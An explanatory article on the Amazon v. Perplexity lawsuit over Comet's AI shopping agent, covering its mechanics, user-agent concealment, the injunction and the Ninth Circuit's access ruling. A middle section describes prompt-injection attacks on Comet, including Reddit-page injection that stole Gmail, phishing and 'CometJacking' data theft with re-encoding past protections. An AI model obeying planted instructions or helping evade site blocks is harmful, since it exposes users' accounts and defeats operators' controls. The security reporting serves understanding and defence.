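# Amazon v. Perplexity: may a platform shut out the AI shopping agent its customer chose?

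## How does Comet shop on Amazon, and how did the two companies end up in court?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a US federal lawsuit over AI software that shops online for a customer. Perplexity, an AI search startup in San Francisco, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which reads web pages, clicks, fills in forms and buys things when the user asks. Amazon did not want the Assistant in its store, and in November 2025 it sued under two laws against computer intrusion, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids conduct while a lawsuit is undecided. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, threw out the order in August,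 and Amazon filed an amended complaint in September.

Much of the quarrel comes down to which computer does what when the Assistant shops, so the mechanics come first.

### Buying a 12-pack

At the appeal hearing in June 2026, Amazon's lawyer asked the judges to picture a user who tells Comet to buy "the 12 pack". The exchange appears in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical essay by a former employee of the browser maker Mozilla who openly sides with users against websites. Suppose the 12-pack is batteries.

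Comet is a browser that runs on the user's laptop. Perplexity built it on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and it works much like Chrome when the Assistant is off. When the user goes to Amazon.com, Comet requests the page from Amazon's server and displays it. After the user logs in with a password, the server sends back a cookie, a unique string of characters that Comet stores on the laptop and returns with each later request. The cookie lets Amazon recognise the customer from one page to the next without asking for the password again.

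To turn on the Assistant, the user clicks a tab in the upper right corner, then types the request for batteries. The Assistant captures the contents of the browser window as either a screenshot or a snapshot of the HTML, the code behind the page. It encrypts the capture and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model chooses the next step and returns an instruction, such as to type certain words into the search box and press enter. The model produces only text, so software inside the browser, which engineers call a harness, turns the instruction into clicks and keystrokes. Amazon's server responds with a page of results, the Assistant captures that page too, and the cycle repeats until the batteries are in the cart.

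Perplexity told the appeals court in its opening brief that the user must give a further manual authorization for the purchase itself, and that the Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account on its own (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). It also said that it uses the captures only to carry out the task and, when necessary, to trace software errors, and that it deletes them within 30 days.

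The Assistant does all this through the links, buttons and forms that Amazon built for people, so it needs no help from Amazon and can shop in a store that has never agreed to deal with it. If a shopping agent relied on a special data feed from the store, the store could easily refuse it by switching off the feed.

### Which computers talk to each other

In the battery purchase, the laptop exchanges pages and clicks with Amazon, and captures and instructions with Perplexity. On the evidence before the appeals court, Perplexity and Amazon do not connect directly. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, wrote that Perplexity's servers "never directly access Amazon's servers". Their brief supported Perplexity, but Amazon's own expert had conceded the same point in the district court. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity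 AI*, the opinion that decided the appeal, adopted the brief's account as the clearest description of the system.

That record may not be final. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that in September 2026 Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

Nobody disputes that the Assistant depends on the second connection. Without it, the Assistant would stop shopping before it bought the batteries, which was the point of the lawyer's example. Educated Guesswork calls this a matter of engineering convenience, since Perplexity could in principle ship a smaller model that runs on the laptop. The central legal question of the appeal became whether this dependence makes Perplexity the one who enters Amazon's computers.

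When the dispute became public, Perplexity said that passwords stay on the user's device (Insurance Journal, 2025). It repeated in a court filing that month that login data never reaches its servers (MLex, *Perplexity AI says it never obtained Amazon’s data in US case*, 2025). This is plausible because the cookie Comet needs to act inside the account can stay on the laptop while the model, running elsewhere, sees only pictures of pages. Amazon's outside lawyer, Kaba (2025), objected in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity's terms of use and privacy notice give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Both statements can be true, because Perplexity may have reserved rights that it does not use.

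An Amazon account also contains private information other than passwords. If the Assistant opens a page that shows a delivery address or past orders, the capture sent to Perplexity can include them. The district judge, Maxine Chesney, saw strong evidence that Perplexity does receive private account information this way. Perplexity answers that the Assistant never sends more than the user can see in the window.

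### The user-agent string

The Assistant is hard for Amazon to detect because its requests come from the customer's own computer and carry the customer's own cookie. The user-agent string, a line in each request that identifies the browser software to the website, could reveal it. Educated Guesswork gives a current example from Chrome on a Mac, which starts with "Mozilla/5.0", then names the operating system, and ends with "Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36".

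The string names Mozilla, Apple's Safari and Chrome because websites have long searched these strings for familiar names and withheld features from browsers they did not recognise. The makers of each new browser therefore copied the names of the older ones. Vivaldi, another browser built on Chromium, mostly sends Chrome's own string, and Brave does something similar much of the time.

A distinctive string is the simplest way for a store to block agents. If every request from the Assistant carried its name, Amazon could set its servers to refuse those requests and let everything else through. The string would also have to change when the Assistant takes over, because the user and the Assistant share the same copy of Comet. Amazon's complaint, excerpted at length in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that other browsers with AI agents distinguish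 the agent from the user, while Comet sends the same string as Chrome even when its agent is acting. Smith placed Perplexity's decision not to send an identifying string "at the core of the dispute".

Perplexity answered that Comet's string is substantially the same as that of other Chromium browsers, including Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera, and that no law requires it to send a different one. One of the points the two companies argue about most is whether a Chrome string amounts to a disguise.

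Amazon could detect the Assistant without the string, but this took skilled work. According to the complaint, "numerous" software engineers and other skilled employees searched network traffic and browser data to isolate the agent's fingerprint, the combination of small technical traits that distinguishes one program's requests from another's. Such a fingerprint may stop working when the software changes. Perplexity, as the browser's maker, writes the string, so it helps Amazon only if Perplexity writes it truthfully.

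### From "Buy with Pro" to the cease-and-desist letter

Most of the detail about how the dispute developed comes from Amazon, in Kaba's letter and the complaint, and Perplexity contests important parts of that account.

The two companies first clashed before Comet existed, over "Buy with Pro", a function Perplexity was offering its paying subscribers in November 2024. Perplexity placed the orders through a small number of Amazon accounts it managed, some with Prime membership, rather than through each subscriber's own account. Kaba wrote that this broke the Prime terms and could make returns difficult for customers, since the order belonged to an account that was not theirs. According to the complaint, Amazon first contacted Perplexity on 19 November 2024. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

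That second promise would matter a good deal because it covers any agent Perplexity might build later, not only "Buy with Pro". The appeal opinion does not mention it. Smith recorded only that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, before Comet's release, that it would not permit the company's AI products in its store, and a one-sided warning is weaker than an agreement.

Comet shops through the user's own Amazon account, whereas under "Buy with Pro" Perplexity held the account and was therefore bound by Amazon's terms for account holders. Amazon's Conditions of Use, its contract with its customers, require AI agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity notes in its brief that Amazon later acknowledged Perplexity is not a party to that contract.

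Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025, at first only for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Amazon noticed the Assistant in its store within weeks. According to the complaint, Amazon contacted Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, on 4 August and told him that agents must act openly in the store and that Comet's agent was not permitted there. Kaba wrote that Perplexity refused to identify the agent. The complaint adds that Shevelenko denied Comet was "agentic" at all, although Perplexity was marketing the browser for its agent.

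Amazon then blocked the Assistant, on 19 August according to the complaint. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that deliberately evaded the block. Smith noted in a footnote that the parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the Assistant's user-agent string after the block first worked, and the court did not settle the matter.

The timing favours Amazon's version, but software companies release updates often, and Kaba did not identify what had changed in the code. Kaba also wrote that Comet was already passing itself off as Chrome when Amazon first detected it, around the start of August. If so, a switch to Chrome's string cannot easily explain how the new version got past a block imposed two weeks later. The letter's accusation that Perplexity was "otherwise modifying" Comet to escape identification could cover some other change.

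According to its complaint, Amazon then held talks with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September. The complaint alleges that he did not deny that the Assistant was shopping without identifying itself. Comet had been available to a limited group of subscribers, but on 2 October Perplexity made it free for everyone, so the problem could now involve any Amazon customer. Kaba cited the wider release as a reason to expect the damage to grow.

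### What the letter demanded

Kaba sent the letter to Srinivas on Friday 31 October 2025. It accused Perplexity of violating the CFAA and the CDAFA, and it required the company to:

- stop using, enabling or deploying Comet's AI agents, or any other means, to enter the Amazon store covertly;
- stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome;
- identify Comet's agents openly whenever they operate in the store, whether users start them from Perplexity's website, from the Assistant's sidebar or in any other way;
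- respect the decisions Amazon makes about agents in its store;
- stop evading Amazon's technical measures;
- confirm by 5 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 3 November that it would comply;
- preserve all documents about Amazon, Comet's AI and the issues in the letter.

Although these items mostly concern openness, together they would have let Amazon decide how long Comet's agent could shop there. Perplexity could have met the third by adding a name to a line of text, but the fourth would have committed it to respecting Amazon's decisions about the agent it had identified. Amazon had already indicated what it would decide. In its public statement on the dispute, it said it had "repeatedly requested that Perplexity remove Amazon from the Comet experience".

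The deadline passed on Monday, and Amazon sued in San Francisco on Tuesday 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) confirms the filing date. Perplexity responded the same day with a blog post that called Amazon's conduct bullying.

Amazon asked for more in its complaint than it had in its letter. It claimed damages "well in excess of $260,000" and wanted Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained and identify every Amazon account that Comet had entered. It also sought an order to stop Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems, or from giving others the means to do so. In the passage that PPC Land quotes, the word "covertly" no longer appears, and there is no exception for an agent that identifies itself. Amazon moved for a preliminary injunction at the same time, so that a judge would have to decide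 within months, long before any trial, whether the Assistant could keep shopping.

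## Is Amazon bullying shoppers' assistants or protecting its customers?

In a blog post of 4 November 2025 titled "Bullying is Not Innovation", Perplexity called Amazon's letter a threat to all internet users (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Much of the post is campaign language, but it also contains an argument.

Perplexity argued that software used to be a tool, like a wrench, but that with AI agents it has also become labour, which people are free to hire. Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", the company wrote in a line quoted by Retail Dive. Perplexity said an assistant acts with the permission of the person who sent it and needs none of its own. It therefore distinguished the Assistant from crawlers and scrapers, which companies use to copy websites for their own purposes. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," it wrote, as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and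 Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Perplexity also argued that Amazon should welcome the Assistant, because easier shopping ought to mean more sales. It concluded that Amazon objects because an agent skips the adverts, sponsored results and upselling.

Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, went further on permission. He said that agents should have "all the same rights and responsibilities as real human users" and that monitoring this was not Amazon's job, The Decoder reported. Including responsibilities weakens his argument somewhat, because Amazon's human customers shop under its Conditions of Use, which require agents to identify themselves. An assistant that relies on a customer's permissions can hardly have more than the customer has. Perplexity can answer that it never agreed to those terms. That is a fair defence against a breach of contract claim, but it does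 not show that the customer could permit an agent to shop without identifying itself.

In a public reply the same day, Amazon wrote that companies that buy from other businesses for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It cited food-delivery apps and restaurants, delivery services and stores, and online travel agencies and airlines as examples. On this view, customers may hire any firm they like, but a shop may refuse to deal with that firm. Amazon was not ruling out all such firms, since its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors the week before that he expected to partner with third-party agents over time.

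The comparison fits "Buy with Pro", where Perplexity placed the orders much as a delivery app might. It fits Comet less well, because Amazon is still dealing with its own customer. Still, the delivery app and the Assistant both come between the seller and the person who wants the goods, and the seller may have to deal with the complaint if either gets the order wrong.

The travel industry hasn't followed Amazon's rule as peacefully as the statement suggests, either. A brief by McSherry and colleagues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites lawsuits by Southwest Airlines against FareChase, a fare-search company, and by Ryanair against Booking.com.

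### Is a Chrome string a lie?

Perplexity's defence, that other Chromium browsers send much the same user-agent string, is a good one for a new browser that wants websites to treat it normally. Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, points out that Mozilla's guidance warns web developers against changing a site's behaviour according to the string, because the method is unreliable and often causes bugs. Rescorla thinks the charge that the agent "poses as a human customer" mostly means that it uses the site the way a person would, which is the purpose of the product.

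The defence is weaker for an agent. Of the browsers Perplexity named, Edge and Opera add a short tag of their own to the Chrome text, so Brave is the better example. But Brave's string conceals only which company made the browser, whereas Amazon wanted to know whether a person or a machine was operating the browser.

Amazon had also asked. Until August 2025, Perplexity could say it was following industry custom. After that, Perplexity knew Amazon would block the Assistant if it could recognise it, and kept sending a string that prevented Amazon from doing so. Perplexity was therefore concealing the Assistant, whether or not any law forbids it.

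Perplexity's better answer is that Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity made this argument to the appeals court, according to PPC Land's report on its brief, and Amazon's requests that Perplexity remove Amazon's store from Comet altogether support it. Some readers will excuse Perplexity for not identifying the Assistant if doing so would have got it blocked, but an assistant that has to hide from the store is rather different from the ordinary hired help Perplexity described.

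Publishers sided with Amazon on this point. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, told the appeals court that its members need to distinguish human readers from bots when deciding whom to let past a paywall. It argued that a bot which misidentifies itself has no real authorization, even with a subscriber's login. PPC Land names The New York Times, The Guardian and News Corp among the publishers behind a second brief for Amazon.

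Some website operators already distrusted Perplexity. Engadget noted that in August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells a bot-blocking service, accused Perplexity of disguising its bots as Chrome on a Mac to enter websites that had blocked them. That accusation concerned Perplexity's crawlers, so it proves nothing about Comet, but it makes it harder to attribute the Chrome string to convention alone.

### Orders hidden in a web page

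Amazon's security argument is mainly about prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text or images that an AI model then follows as instructions. The attack works because a model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish the two. Rescorla gives the example of an employer who asks a model to rate a job candidate and pastes in a CV. If the CV opens with "very highly, like 10/10", the model may read those words as the end of the employer's instruction and give the top mark.

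An attacker can hide the planted text from human readers, for example as a faint pattern in a photograph. Telling the model to ignore such text does not work well, and Rescorla describes more elaborate defences, such as Google's CaMeL, as incomplete.

A shopping agent can pick up planted instructions from an unrelated website or from Amazon's own store. In the first case, the attack spreads from the website to the user's Amazon account. Browser makers could in theory prevent this by keeping what the agent reads on one site separate from what it may do on another. In the second case, a dishonest battery seller could hide an instruction to choose his batteries in a product photo or description. This is harder to stop because the agent has to read the listings to do its job. In a worse case, the attacker could have the agent buy goods or write fake reviews. If Perplexity's manual approval step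 for purchases works as described, it gives the user a chance to catch an unwanted purchase.

Researchers showed in 2025 that such attacks worked on Comet:

- Brave, which makes a competing browser, had Comet summarise a Reddit page that contained planted instructions. The attack ended with control of the user's Perplexity account and the theft of email from Gmail.
- In a test from audits by Brave and the security company Guardio, Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent website and asked its user for bank login details without any warning. Kaba quoted a press report of this in Amazon's letter.
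- Kaba also cited "CometJacking", an attack in which one click on a link could turn the Assistant into a data thief. A trivial re-encoding of the stolen data was enough to get it past Perplexity's protections.

These are serious faults, but none of the three demonstrations involved shopping on Amazon. Amazon told the appeals court that a robust record supported the injunction (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Smith found the security part of that record weak. Only one of the risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the expert had admitted he could not fully replicate the risks, and that the company had since addressed them.

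Smith accepted that the declaration gave some support to Amazon's fears, but he counted Perplexity's improvements, which his opinion does not describe, as at least a partial answer. His finding concerns what Amazon had proved by then and does not establish that Comet is safe. A company can fix the faults that researchers report without fixing the model's difficulty in telling instructions from content.

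A truthful label would have some security value, because Amazon could watch an agent's session more closely or ask the customer to confirm anything unusual. Rescorla still doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit. He argues that ordinary browser flaws can expose customers to the same kinds of theft, and he asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers who are slow to fix them. He concedes that such flaws are usually too valuable to waste on stealing an iPad, and that prompt injection could become a bigger problem for shoppers if it proves cheap and easy. He also recalls that Amazon once warned its users that Honey, a browser add-on that finds coupons, was a "security risk".

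### Price, delivery and recommendations

Kaba wrote that Comet "may not select the best price, delivery method, or recommendations", and that customers might miss important product information. The only concrete example was a believable but small flaw: Comet did not offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery, which can bring goods sooner and reduce the number of shipments.

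Jassy was blunter on the call with investors, saying that third-party agents had no personalization or shopping history and often got prices and delivery estimates wrong. Retail Dive quoted these remarks in its report on the lawsuit, but Jassy was describing outside agents in general, and his complaint fits Comet poorly. The Assistant reads the pages that Amazon sends to a logged-in customer, so the prices and delivery dates it sees are Amazon's own. It can still choose badly, and a customer who has left the search to it may not notice.

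To keep its injunction, Amazon had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that paying damages later could not put right. Lost customers and lost goodwill can qualify. Smith called Amazon's evidence of either "weak". He contrasted it with an older case in which customs officials had detained goods that a company had already promised to new customers. Those customers would not get their orders, so the damage to goodwill was obvious. A worse shopping experience is more abstract, and Smith was unsure how much it would hurt Amazon's reputation, since people who chose to use the Assistant might blame it instead of Amazon.

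Perplexity added that Amazon had produced no evidence that any customer had complained. This counts against Amazon, but less than it seems to. A customer who receives the wrong batteries may complain without mentioning Comet, and Perplexity had made it hard for Amazon to tell which orders the Assistant had handled.

### The $68.6 billion motive

Amazon made $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), up from $56 billion, or 9% of its total sales, in 2024, according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries 'bully' over Amazon's legal threats* (2025). Most of the money comes from sponsored listings, which sellers pay Amazon to display prominently in search results. Jeff Green, who runs the advertising company The Trade Desk, put their share of the revenue at roughly 90%.

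Sellers pay for these places because people look at them. If a user asks the Assistant for the cheapest 12-pack of batteries with good reviews, it can read all the listings, discard the sponsored ones and put an unsponsored pack in the cart, and the user may never see an advert. If enough customers shopped this way, sellers would have little reason to pay for the top of the page. How much Amazon would lose depends partly on how Perplexity builds the Assistant, since a model might also pick the sponsored product.

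Amazon's complaint raised advertising as a matter of cost. Its advertisers pay to reach humans, so it has to detect and remove ad views generated by agents before billing them (PPC Land quotes the passage). A truthful user-agent string would make this much easier, which is a respectable reason to want one. Perplexity's lawyers instead told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

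The evidence for this motive is circumstantial but fairly strong. It does not include a figure for the advertising revenue Comet has cost Amazon, which was probably small in 2025. Jassy told investors that search engines accounted for a very small part of Amazon's referral traffic (visitors who arrive from elsewhere), and third-party agents for a very small part of that. If advertising was the reason for the lawsuit, Amazon acted early, before many of its customers were used to shopping through an agent. Eric Seufert, an advertising analyst quoted by PPC Land, expects retailers in general to resist shopping agents because they want to control the customer relationship and use their customer data to sell advertising.

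Amazon's security worries may be valid despite its commercial motive. But that motive helps explain why a label might not have satisfied Amazon, since an agent that identifies itself skips the adverts as easily as one that does not.

### What Perplexity stands to gain

Perplexity promised in its post that a user's agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon". Kaba gave some reason for caution in Amazon's letter, observing that Perplexity's terms grant it broad rights to collect customers' data and disclaim any responsibility for keeping the data secure. According to The Decoder, Perplexity denies that Comet scrapes Amazon's data or trains AI models on it.

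Shopping histories would be useful to Perplexity, which has its own shopping business. Fortune (2024) reported that when Perplexity introduced shopping tools in November 2024, it placed some Best Buy orders on customers' behalf and paid the shipping itself. It also opened a programme for merchants to supply product data and perhaps sell directly inside its search engine. Srinivas said that Perplexity would take no commission. Perplexity accuses Amazon of steering shoppers, but Srinivas said that he did not fully understand how Perplexity's own AI steered them to certain products.

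Fortune (2025) quoted Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, in March 2025 on an arrangement that spared the company from dealing closely with merchants' checkouts. *Perplexity Launches New AI Shopping Experience With Instant Checkout* describes a later version of the product, in which users can pay through PayPal while the retailer remains the seller. Perplexity is therefore competing with Amazon to be where people start shopping, and it could one day charge for that position, as Amazon does.

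Amazon was looking into Perplexity's conduct before Comet existed. According to Fortune (2024), Perplexity was renting servers from Amazon's cloud division in June 2024, and Amazon was reviewing a Wired report that Perplexity appeared to scrape websites that had forbidden it.

Rescorla, who sympathises with Perplexity's side, concedes that users depend on the company's restraint. Perplexity can update Comet remotely, and nothing in the design of such a browser stops its maker from sending it commands the user never asked for. He does not suggest Perplexity has done so.

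### Could a website ban ad blockers too?

Rescorla's main objection is that Amazon's argument does not depend on AI. Amazon sets terms for the software its customers use, Comet does not follow them and gets around a block, and Amazon holds Comet's maker responsible. By the same logic, a website could forbid ad blockers in its terms, block the Brave browser, which has one built in, and then sue Brave for not identifying itself.

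Rescorla argues that a browser should serve its user even when the website would prefer otherwise. He cites design principles from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, that put users' needs first. The danger he describes is plausible, since the publisher Axel Springer has already sued Eyeo over ad blocking, on copyright grounds. The American Civil Liberties Union warns in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that a win for Amazon could also endanger price trackers, translation tools and screen readers for people with low vision.

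The best reply is a narrower rule. News/Media Alliance asked the court to rule only on automated tools that enter password-protected areas after the owner has expressly refused them. Most of Amazon's product pages are open to anyone, as EFF points out, so an agent could still compare batteries for a user who had not logged in.

An ad blocker changes how a page appears on the user's own screen, while the Assistant sends new requests from inside the customer's account, can help spend money there, and passes captures of private pages to another company. A court could restrict the Assistant because of that combination without restricting ad blockers or screen readers.

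Some other tools share one feature with the Assistant. A translation service may send the text of a private page to its maker's servers, and a user's own script may click buttons without supervision. To avoid covering these tools, the rule would have to apply only to software that does both. Perplexity could then avoid the rule by running a smaller model on the user's laptop and keeping the captures there. The Assistant would still shop in the customer's account and could still ignore the adverts, and Rescorla doubts that Amazon would be any happier with it.

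## Who enters Amazon's computers when the agent shops, the user or Perplexity?

To win its main claim under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove five things:

- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
- It did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had.
- It obtained information by doing so.
- The information came from a "protected computer", a term that covers any machine used in interstate commerce.
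- The resulting losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Access is the act of entering, and authorization is permission to enter. A guest and a burglar both enter the house, but only the guest has permission. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for a Harvard law and technology journal, that defendants in CFAA cases rarely deny that they entered. Courts have therefore written much more about permission than about what counts as entering.

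The Supreme Court discussed authorization and access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because his login allowed the search. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, and described access as entering a computer system or a part of one.

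### Facebook's veto

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Its promotional campaign caused messages to go out within Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued. Power's users had consented, but the court held that Power also needed permission from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers, and that Facebook had withdrawn that permission.

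District Judge Chesney applied the same rule to Perplexity on 9 March 2026, although she had indicated at a hearing three days earlier that the case was close. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), she found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". For the $5,000 loss, she counted the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block the Assistant.

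Perplexity had questioned whether such costs count, since language in *Van Buren* suggests that a "loss" must come from technological harm, such as corrupted files. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (McCarthy, 2026), a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, says Chesney acknowledged the question and resolved it in Amazon's favour without explaining why. If a court accepted Perplexity's reading, Amazon could struggle to show $5,000 in losses, because it had spent the money on finding the agent and keeping it out.

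Chesney's injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's password-protected systems, and from creating, using or taking over Amazon accounts for them. Perplexity also had to destroy the customer data it had obtained through that access, including copies held by its contractors, and certify that it had complied. Perplexity objected that it would lose its head start in AI shopping and its multimillion-dollar investment in Comet. Chesney answered that Perplexity could still run Comet everywhere else on the web.

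Courts often require the winner of a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond, based on its market valuation. Chesney required no bond because the order did not affect the whole company and she had too little information to value the part it did affect.

Despite the refusal, the injunction never took effect. Chesney had delayed her order for seven days, and on 17 March two appeals judges, Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay (SiliconANGLE, 2026), suspended it. The Ninth Circuit then kept it on hold for the rest of the appeal.

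McCarthy called Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. Chesney had not considered whether an agent is more like a browser or more like a human assistant with a borrowed password. McCarthy thinks the comparison with Power Ventures is imperfect, because Power copied people's data into a competing service and advertised itself through their contacts, whereas Comet's user is simply shopping. Chesney's result is unsurprising despite this real difference. McCarthy concedes that a login combined with a cease-and-desist letter has almost always been enough for a CFAA violation, and a district judge in California has to follow the Ninth Circuit.

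### How the appeals court decided that the user enters

The three judges who heard the appeal on 11 June asked whether ambiguity in a 1986 law should count in Perplexity's favour, and raised broader questions about an AI agent's intent (Swift, 2026, *Amazon, Perplexity case a test of ability to fit agentic AI*). Judge Milan Smith's opinion of 4 August decided the appeal on access alone.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person, and held that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The Assistant therefore can't be the one who enters, but Perplexity could be, because the legal definition of a person he cited includes companies. He still had to decide whether Perplexity enters Amazon's computers through the Assistant.

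Following *Van Buren*, Smith took access to mean gaining entry. On the evidence before him, only the user's laptop communicates with Amazon. He held that receiving the captures and sending the instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's servers; the user enters them, with the Assistant's help.

He gave little reasoning for this last step, and the lack of a connection between the two companies' servers is not enough to justify it. A hacker who breaks into a bank's computers through a stranger's hijacked laptop has still broken into them. Smith allowed for a similar possibility when he left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant in a way that gained it entry. Control matters, then, but he did not say how much is enough. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Goldman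 describes the line as undefined and "currently invisible", and expects inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

Neither side's preferred precedent settled the question. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. Smith wrote that the two cases differ "in several respects", but he specified only this difference, which concerns what the earlier judges discussed rather than what Power did. He also admitted that their opinion implied that Power had entered Facebook's servers.

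Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court declined to impose CFAA liability for a browser extension. The extension recorded what Facebook sent to users in their normal browsing and passed it to BrandTotal. Smith thought the Assistant did more than collect data passively.

He found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule matters even in a lawsuit between companies, because the same words of the CFAA also define a crime, and courts must give them the same meaning in lawsuits and prosecutions. This is so even though victims have been able to sue under the CFAA for more than three decades, as News/Media Alliance pointed out when it objected to Perplexity's description of the CFAA as a criminal anti-hacking statute.

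Smith also worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who asked the Assistant for batteries might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. He doubted that Congress had intended this.

His own answer does not entirely remove the danger, because it makes the shopper the person whose permission counts. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against Perplexity's users. They would have a good defence, since their passwords work and the *Van Buren* court warned against turning everyday computer use into a crime. But that court did not decide whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can make access unauthorised, so Amazon's terms for its customers could matter.

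Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, but the reason is less convincing here. The CDAFA also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer, and its definition of access includes instructing a computer or causing input to it. Smith accepted that this might be broader than the CFAA, but he held that the question was still which person accesses the computer or causes the access, and he again named the user. Yet when Perplexity's server chooses a button and the browser clicks it, Perplexity seems to cause input to Amazon's computers, even if the customer does too. Smith did not explain why only one of them can be responsible.

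The court threw out the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove access and its evidence of harm was weak. It did not decide whether Amazon's refusal overrides the customer's permission, or which costs count toward the $5,000. It also did not rule on Amazon's second CFAA claim, that Perplexity entered with intent to defraud by concealing the agent. Chesney had not addressed that claim, and Amazon did not argue it on appeal. Smith also left tort claims open and limited the decision to the facts in the record. *Power Ventures* still applies to a company that does enter.

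### Cutting the cord, and other tests

At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer, Hagan Scotten, argued that the user could not be the only one entering Amazon's computers, because the Assistant depends on Perplexity's servers. If someone cuts the connection to those servers, "everything stops", he told the judges, according to Rescorla's transcription in Educated Guesswork.

But being necessary to a purchase is too weak a test of who enters Amazon's computers. The Assistant also cannot shop without the user's request or the user's internet provider, and nobody would say the provider enters Amazon's computers. Scotten's narrower point, that the user is not acting alone, is harder to dismiss. Smith never discussed whether the user and Perplexity might both be entering.

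If Perplexity instead ran a smaller model on the laptop, the Assistant would keep shopping after someone cut its connection to Perplexity. Perplexity would therefore pass Scotten's test, though Amazon would receive much the same clicks from the same machine. Perplexity might not give up much control, because, as Rescorla notes, it could still update the model remotely. Under the appeals court's reasoning, this version would be safer for Perplexity than the real one.

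Perplexity would face more risk if the Assistant ran on Perplexity's own computers. Those computers would connect to Amazon's directly, and Perplexity would lose the fact that most helps its case, even though the customer would have typed the same request and received the same batteries. Wu observes that agents are moving onto computers their makers run, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses its own virtual computer. Wu reasonably concludes that the location of the software is not a durable test.

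A third design is the most awkward for the appeals court. In this design, a browser maker bypasses the AI model and sends its own commands through the customer's browser, for instance to collect Amazon's prices while the customer is logged in. Every request would still come from the customer's laptop, and the maker's servers would never contact Amazon's. Rescorla thinks most technologists would nevertheless say the maker was accessing the site, and he notes that some scraping systems already send their traffic through home computers.

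The lack of a connection would protect this maker just as it protected Perplexity, which can't be right. A court could hold the maker responsible under the exception for control, but it would then have to explain how those commands differ from the instructions Perplexity sends for every click.

Courts have faced a similar problem before. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a case about software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce concert tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers operated the software, and RMG relayed their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Like RMG, Perplexity supplies a tool and helps every time a customer uses it.

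### Whose errand is it?

A shopping agent can use the same connections to order batteries and to survey prices secretly, but the customer asked only for the order. Several legal writers think the case should depend on whether the customer asked for what the agent did.

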